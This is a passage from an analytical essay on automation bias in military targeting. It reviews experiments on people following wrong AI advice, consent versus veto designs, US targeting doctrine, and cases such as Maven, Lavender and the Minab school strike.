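The paper's statistical model of the trials with wrong AI advice is more useful. It predicts that cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. These figures probably understate the advice's influence, because some people had already chosen the same wrong answer and so couldn't switch to it.

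The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right compared with 52% for the civilians. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a clear difference, which they think may come from military training. Other explanations are possible, since fewer than half of the cadets invited took part and the civilians had answered three years earlier, when AI was less familiar.

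Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" (8.5%) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). The civilians hardly reacted to the description. In the experiment, the description had no relation to whether the advice was right, though Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-judged trust, as it would be in ordinary life. A few words about the adviser's quality changed the cadets' judgements while the evidence stayed the same, so a displayed priority might too.

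### Random advice about drone strikes

People deferred to the machine much more often in an experiment where they couldn't check the evidence again. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight images in about five seconds, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its answer, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

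The robot agreed or disagreed with participants at random, though they didn't know that. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment, which had 135 participants, and 67.3% of the time in the second, which had 423. In the first experiment, their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% when the robot disagreed.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, noting that the robot had introduced itself as fallible. But participants never learned whether an answer was right, so they couldn't discover that the advice was worthless. Those in the second experiment also rated the robot as more capable than themselves, a belief that gave them good reason to follow its advice. Unlike the participants, an officer reviewing a target file can look at the photograph again.

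The details fit the idea that trust lowers the threshold for approval and matters most in borderline cases. In the first experiment, people who changed their answer after the machine disagreed had an average initial confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. People were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so the thought of killing civilians made them more cautious even in a simulation.

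The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an experiment that found no automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's advice. Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants got more detailed information. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which is probably an account of the same experiment, used a close replica of an AI system for military targeting.

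This is evidence that officers may not favour a target just because a machine proposed it. But comparing two sources can't show whether people defer too much to both. Willingness to approve also doesn't measure how well officers tell good recommendations from bad ones.

### How often people accept wrong recommendations

A recent pilot study, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, comes closer to item-by-item approval. Its participants, mostly nurses, accepted or rejected AI recommendations in two series of 21 invented cases. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and about 84% of the correct ones. At the same rates, an officer reviewing Tuesday's list would approve about 13 of the 16 weapons stores and two of the four civilian buildings.

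In signal detection terms, the clinicians' $d'$ was about 1.0, meaning they could tell good recommendations from bad ones, but not well. They accepted the first wrong recommendation 41% of the time and later wrong ones 51% of the time. Their trust may have grown as they went on. But each position in the series held a different case, so the later mistakes may instead have been harder to spot.

People can follow wrong advice even when the right answer is fairly obvious. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants judged whether samples contained more dark or light cells. On samples with 60% dark cells, people without help made mistakes 4% of the time. Those whose AI gave the wrong answer on these samples made mistakes 35% of the time, or 32% if they had been warned that the AI could be wrong.

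These results count against the argument that trust matters only in borderline cases. Many participants may have stopped looking at the cells. If they accepted the AI's answer without checking in 30% of cases, and otherwise judged as well as people working alone, they would make mistakes about 33% of the time (0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.04). The results also varied widely between people, as they would if some copied the AI and others ignored it. A large change of threshold could produce the same average, so researchers would need to know how long people looked at each sample to tell the two explanations apart.

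Discrimination scores can mislead here as well. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) tested whether people could tell if two photographs showed the same face. When the AI was wrong, people's discrimination fell and their threshold generally shifted. A change of threshold is enough to explain a fall in discrimination, so the fall doesn't establish that people looked less carefully.

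Suppose an officer has a $d'$ of 1.5 and reads every file. He lowers his threshold by 0.73 when the software recommends approval and raises it by the same amount when it recommends rejection. If we test him only on cases where the software is wrong, he applies the stricter threshold to every valid target and the more lenient one to every invalid target. He would approve 51% of the valid targets and 49% of the invalid ones. His apparent $d'$ would be close to zero, although his actual $d'$ is still 1.5.

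The table compares how often people followed bad advice. The percentages measure different things, so differences in trust explain only part of the large gaps between them.

| Experiment | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Switches to the wrong answer when the AI was wrong | 8% |
| Kahn and colleagues, civilians | The same | 18% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | Reversals when a random adviser disagreed | 58% |
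| Holbrook and colleagues, second experiment | The same | 67% |
| Pilot study of clinicians | Wrong recommendations accepted | 50% |
| Dark and light cells, no warning | Mistakes when the AI was wrong (4% without AI) | 35% |

Asking people to decide before they see the advice may help. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), participants who had already given an answer were sceptical of advice that contradicted it. They felt more confident when they rejected bad advice than when they accepted good advice. But participants in the aircraft and drone experiments had also answered first, and many still deferred to the advice. An officer could decide on each building before seeing its priority, but he would then lose any useful information in the ranking.

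A displayed confidence figure resembles a rank more than a plain recommendation does, because it varies from item to item. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) describes an experiment in which students steered ships away from collisions with the help of software that was right 75% of the time. Some of them saw a confidence figure beside each recommendation. To make the figure believable, the researchers tied it to the software's real reliability and to how hard the situation looked. This is sensible for testing a product, but if people accept more recommendations that carry high confidence figures, the cause may be the figure or the easier situation. A ranked target list has the same problem, since the buildings at the top usually have the best files.

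### Consent and objection

A machine can wait until a person agrees, which researchers call management by consent, or it can go ahead unless the person objects. Experiments can vary the default by comparing the two.

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, had 41 people supervise four simulated drones on five-minute reconnaissance missions. The drones photographed possible targets, and someone had to classify each one as friendly, neutral or enemy. Every participant tried four versions of the task.

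- In the manual version, the participant classified every target without help.
- In the advice version, the drone suggested a label, but the participant still had to select one.
- In the consent version, the drone's label was already selected, and the participant had to confirm or change it.
- In the veto version, the drone confirmed its own label, and the participant could review and change it afterwards.

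Overall accuracy was almost the same with consent (89.1%) and veto (88.5%), and lower with advice (85.0%) and no help (84.3%). In each mission that had machine labels, the drones mislabelled two targets. People left more of these mistakes uncorrected as the drones took over more of the task, and the most in the veto version.

The similar accuracy is only limited reassurance, because it mostly reflects the drones' own work. They correctly labelled 22 of the 24 targets they found, so a person who did nothing in the veto version would still have 92% of those labels right. A human check matters for the two mistakes, and people corrected fewer of those when the labels went through without their approval.

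In the approval formula, the default $d$ is 1 for the veto version because an unexamined label stands. For the consent version, $d$ is officially 0 because an unconfirmed label doesn't go through. But the label is already selected, so a person can confirm it without looking at the picture. Participants had five minutes for 24 targets, an average of 12.5 seconds each, and they also had four video feeds to watch.

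The same choice could decide whether approval rates fall or rise down the list. Suppose an officer starts at the top of a list of 20 buildings and reads only the first 12 files before the deadline. Even if the officer reads those files with the same care on either screen, the approval rate for the last eight buildings would be 0% on a consent screen, where none of them becomes a target, and 100% on a veto screen, where all of them do.

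Rebensky and colleagues favour consent for reconnaissance, but suggest that missile strikes might call for the advice version, in which the person has to select the answer. They also mention earlier drone research by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in which performance improved most when the machine needed the person's consent. However, participants found the advice version about as demanding as working without help, and were hardly more accurate.

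Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied 30 Boeing 757 pilots in eight simulated descents. They varied the time pressure, the display and the type of conflict to see how these affected the pilots' ability to make informed decisions about the machine's proposals. Requiring a pilot's approval for every change of course doesn't ensure informed consent, because a pilot in a hurry can still approve a change she has misunderstood.

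### Doctors who dismiss alerts

In hospitals, by contrast, doctors often reject software recommendations out of habit. Medical software warns them about dangerous drug combinations and reminds them of overdue tests, and they accept or override each message. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used health records to study why doctors ignore so many of these messages. Doctors were less likely to accept reminders as they received more of them.

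They considered two explanations. Doctors may have too much work and too many useless messages, or they may stop noticing a message they have seen many times. In target review, overload would affect decisions on long lists and busy days, even if every building was new. Repetition would affect an officer who sees the same building every morning. He might reject it by habit in the second week, even if new evidence had made the case for it much stronger.

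Medical records are weaker evidence than an experiment, because doctors who receive many reminders may have sicker patients, and the extra reminders may be less useful. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a study that found a similar pattern among British nurses. Those who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than those who received fewer than ten. The review notes that the study was limited because it relied partly on nurses' own reports and measured them only once.

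Busy doctors dismiss the machine's alerts, whereas the drone supervisors let its labels stand. In both cases, people with little time took the response that needed the least work. A doctor who receives an alert has already decided what to prescribe, and dismissing it lets her carry on. In the veto version of the drone task, supervisors could carry on by leaving the label alone. An officer's default may therefore depend on whether it is quicker to approve a building or to reject it. If rejection requires a written reason and approval requires one click, officers will probably approve files they haven't read.

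### What a rank leaves out

A recommendation to approve is a judgment about one building. A rank of 3 means only that the software put two buildings ahead of this one and the rest behind it, so a building can rank first even when every building on the list is a poor target.

Suppose the software perfectly sorts two lists of 20 buildings, the first with 16 weapons stores and the second with two. Number 5 is a weapons store on the first list but not on the second, although the screen displays "priority 5 of 20" both times. If the software also made recommendations, it would recommend 16 buildings on the first list and two on the second. To draw a conclusion from the rank alone, an officer needs a belief about how many good targets the list contains, and experiments on recommendations don't test that belief.

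Trust in a recommendation also may not produce an approval gradient. If the software recommends all 20 buildings, an officer who trusts its recommendations will behave like the earlier officer who trusted the whole list. The experiments with aircraft, drones and patients are therefore better evidence of how much trust raises approvals overall than of how approvals change from the top of the list to the bottom. Trust in the order itself must have another source, such as the slow learning that Fong and colleagues observed in shoppers.

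War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes a commander who overrates a recommendation but can still see the other targets from one whose software filters the options, which can remove targets before the commander knows they were available. Even a careful review of the 20 buildings would not reveal a more urgent target that the software had left off.

None of these experiments varies the displayed rank of the same evidence and requires a yes-or-no answer. The closest is a study of fingerprint examiners, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011). When police search a database for a fingerprint from a crime scene, the software lists possible matches with the most similar print first. Dror and Wertheim inserted thousands of altered lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners. Some lists included the true match, which they placed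 first, last or close to either end.

The position of the match affected the examiners' decisions. When they wrongly identified a print as the match, it was more likely to be near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down the same list. The examiners were trained and believed they were doing real work, in which a false match can send an innocent person to prison, so the study is good evidence that expertise and serious consequences don't remove position bias.

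This is weaker evidence that trust in the ranker caused the effect. Examiners presumably started at the top, so rank and order of review coincided, and the effect was tied especially to short comparison times. The software's similarity scores had no effect on examiners. If they had been relying on the software's assessment, the scores might have mattered too, although examiners may have found the order easier to use than the numbers.

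Also, only one person can have left a particular fingerprint, so an examiner who accepts the second print on a list has a reason to reject everything below it and little reason to keep looking. But an officer who approves the second building on his list still has to decide about the remaining 18, any number of which may be weapons stores.

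## What is publicly known about how ranked targets are reviewed

In target review, the armed forces decide whether reviewers may skip an item and what a skipped item counts as, as a researcher does in an experiment. The armed forces publish only part of their procedure. US doctrine is the most detailed public source, though staff in a hurry may not follow it.

### From nomination to an approved list

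The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes how a target for a planned attack gets onto an approved list.

1. Staff nominate a possible target and open an electronic folder on it. Once the folder meets a set standard, the target becomes a candidate.
2. Intelligence agencies may vet the candidate, which means checking that it is what the staff think it is.
3. A validation board or similar body checks the candidate against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement.
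4. The air, land and other parts of the force nominate validated targets to attack in a particular period, such as one day.
5. Staff merge these nominations into a draft list in order of priority.
6. The commander, or somebody with delegated authority, approves the draft, rejects it or approves it with changes.

When staff nominate targets, they pick some and needn't respond to the others, much as in a choose-one task. Validation is closest to item-by-item approval, because a candidate can't advance without it. A candidate the board never reaches stays a candidate, so the official default is 0. It is unclear whether boards discuss candidates separately or approve them in batches.

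The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional. They intend it for targets that staff may have misidentified or that civilians may also use, and they advise against vetting every target because that would overload the agencies. Some targets therefore probably reach the board without any outside check. When a target is vetted, the results don't bind the commander.

The commander's task is different because one signature approves the whole list. If he approves a draft without mentioning number 17, that target is approved too. Its default is effectively 1, as on the review screen where all 20 boxes were already ticked. Position bias could then appear only in which targets he removes. If he studied the top of the list more carefully, he would remove more of the bad targets there and leave more of those near the bottom.

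The commander also has reasons to remove very few targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that removing one target from a list can make the whole list ineffective. Staff normally brief the commander on a summary of the plan, and they settle most disputes before the senior targeting board meets. In a sample agenda for that board, approving the list is the last of five items.

Some targets get individual attention later. If staff expect harm to civilians above a set limit, they refer the target to the defence secretary or the president. Before an attack, staff should also check that the target is still useful and that its location is correct.

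Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that staff have mostly built target lists in spreadsheets and slides, and that headquarters often hold different versions. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list but another works from an old copy, the building may still be attacked.

### What a high priority means

In doctrine, priority mostly reflects importance. The commander ranks objectives, and staff consider how much a target contributes to the enemy's operations, how quickly the enemy could repair it and how vulnerable it is. None of these factors measures how likely the target is to be what staff think it is, so a high priority based on them gives a reviewer no reason to demand less evidence.

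Rank also affects what happens after approval. A draft list may contain more targets than the force can attack, so staff draw a "cut line" where they expect resources to run out. With 300 targets and enough aircraft for 200, a target ranked 250th would probably not be attacked that day even if every reviewer had approved it. The line is only an estimate, and planners may attack targets out of order. Strike records by rank would therefore be a poor substitute for approval records by rank.

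### The time available

According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the planning cycle for air attacks routinely handles hundreds of targets. Staff have about 24 hours to develop, nominate and prioritise them, and the list closes 36 hours before the attacks begin. A single board considering 300 targets one at a time for 24 hours without a break would have 4.8 minutes for each. In practice, many people share the work, and staff may have prepared some target folders years earlier.

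The army's stated goal for the Maven Smart System was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to a 2024 report quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. At that rate, one person would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, and 20 people sharing them equally would have 72 seconds. Not all of these decisions would be target approvals. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders impressed by such speed may underestimate how many people and how much time a judgement needs.

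*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. That is about one target every 86 seconds, but this average doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target.

### What Maven users see

Maven's software looks for objects such as vehicles in satellite and drone images and draws a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts are responsible for checking these labels. In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, the user then selects a detected target and compares the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. An algorithm can rank those weapons.

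On this account, the demonstrations show a user choosing one target and one weapon for it, and the ranking applies to the weapons. Maven also helps staff to prioritise targets, but it is hard to tell from the demonstrations what a person reviewing a list of prioritised targets would see. The display may differ between users, since Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that systems of this kind let people design their own. They also warn that image classifiers can report high confidence in a wrong answer, so a score on the screen could mislead a reviewer who trusted it.

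In March 2026, a US defence official told MIT Technology Review that the military might use generative AI to rank lists of targets, which people would then vet. This is the public statement closest to Tuesday's review of 20 buildings, but it describes a possible use, and "vet" is ambiguous. In doctrine, vetting is the optional check by intelligence agencies. The official may have meant that somebody would rule on every target, or only that somebody would look over the list before signing it.

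### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known account of people reviewing scored targets comes from Israel. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that software called Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Officers spent about 20 seconds on each person it marked for attack, mostly to check that the target was a man. Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites reporting that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations like human decisions.

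The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was a militant. It said that its systems were tools for analysts and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If Abraham's account is right, officers ruled on each person but examined almost none of the evidence. Checking that a target is a man catches the software's mistakes about women but none of its mistakes about men, so for men the default was close to 1. The military's denial conflicts with this account on whether analysts looked at independent evidence, which is the most important point here. A rule requiring them to look doesn't establish how long they spent, because officers under pressure can break it.

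Neither account is enough to determine whether approvals varied with the score. Officers may not have seen the scores of the people they reviewed. If officers reviewed only people above some cutoff, those people's scores would have varied less than scores in the whole population.

### One detection during a raid

Some machine-aided decisions involve no list. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, describes one such decision during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

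The commander apparently had only one new detection to decide on in the middle of a raid, so position bias could hardly have affected the decision. Trust in the software could have, but it is unclear what else the commander saw or how long the decision took.

The investigation is mainly about Somalia, where Maven's software arrived in December 2017. Colin Carroll, who led its integration, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known US conflicts. This remark may mean that controls were looser, but it doesn't describe how anyone reviewed a target.

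### A school that had been reviewed several times

On 28 February 2026, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. In July, Senator Schiff's office (2026) published a letter in which 25 senators cited reports of at least 175 deaths, including about 120 children. According to the press reports they summarised, an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but entered the note in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times without updating the database.

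One source told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the building had been an approved target, listed as a factory. Another thought the intended target might have been a nearby arms depot. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting, the target-development platform contained alerts that the intelligence was out of date, but officials ignored them for "expediency".

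If these reports are right, an officer could have read the whole file carefully and still approved the school, because the evidence against approving it was in another system. Reviewing the same file several times did not provide independent checks. The alerts were a separate chance to catch the mistake, but people could evidently proceed without resolving them.

How much AI contributed to the strike on an Iranian school is uncertain. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review named overreliance on AI as one cause, along with old intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. This second-hand account comes from an openly partisan newsletter and doesn't establish that software ranked the school or that a reviewer relied on the rank.

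The proposed remedies differ in how much independent evidence they would give reviewers. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This would help only if the software hadn't already used that source; otherwise the commander would count the same evidence twice. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that US Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. That could catch old data, but agreement between two programs is weaker evidence if both rely on the same database.

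### Testimony about the approval button

At a September 2026 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She argued that the person making the final decision may lack the time, information or ability to challenge a recommendation, and said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

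Her point fits the earlier example of an officer who presses "approve" 20 times in 20 seconds. It is a warning about what can happen, but the coverage gives no figures for how often it does. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, asked whether anyone could audit a system's decisions afterwards.

### The cases compared

In the table, "unknown" means that the public accounts discussed here leave the point open.

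| Case | Is an answer needed for every target? | What happens without one? | Does the reviewer see a rank or score? | Can the reviewer stop early? | Is the evidence independent of the ranker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation board, US doctrine | Yes, before a target can advance; possibly in batches | It stays a candidate | Final priority comes later; software scores unknown | Unknown | Unknown; outside vetting is optional |
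| Commander's approval, US doctrine | No, one decision covers the list | The list waits; once he approves it, targets he didn't mention pass | Priority order | Yes, he can sign without studying every target | Unknown; staff who recommend the list also brief him |
| Maven, public demonstrations | No, the user selects a target | Presumably no strike | Ranked weapons; target ranks unknown | Yes | Unknown |
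| Generative AI ranking, possible use | Unknown | Unknown | Probably a rank | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lavender, as +972 reported it | Apparently, for each person marked | Unknown | Scores existed; unknown whether reviewers saw them | Unknown | Apparently little; the military says analysts check independently |
| Syria raid, 2019 | One target, no list | Presumably no attack | Unknown | Does not apply | Unknown |
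| Minab school, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown; officials reportedly bypassed alerts | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; a contrary note was in another system |

### Approval rates and casualty figures

None of these accounts gives approval rates by rank. Other published sources may, but secrecy makes it unlikely that many do. Shabibi notes that even the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven aided is classified.

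Casualty figures are easier to find, and Shabibi's investigation reports that civilian harm rose when the US military introduced Maven. But deaths depend on how many targets reviewers receive as well as how accurately they judge them. Suppose a fifth of proposed targets are invalid and reviewers wrongly approve 10% of those. With 100 proposals, they approve two invalid targets. If software raises the number of proposals to 1,000 and the reviewers improve, wrongly approving only 5% of invalid targets, they approve ten, five times as many as before.

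Deaths are also a poor guide to whether an approval was right. A night strike on a bakery mistaken for a weapons store might kill nobody, while a strike on a real weapons store might kill the family next door. Wrongly rejected targets don't appear in records of strike casualties, and a death toll doesn't show where the target was ranked.
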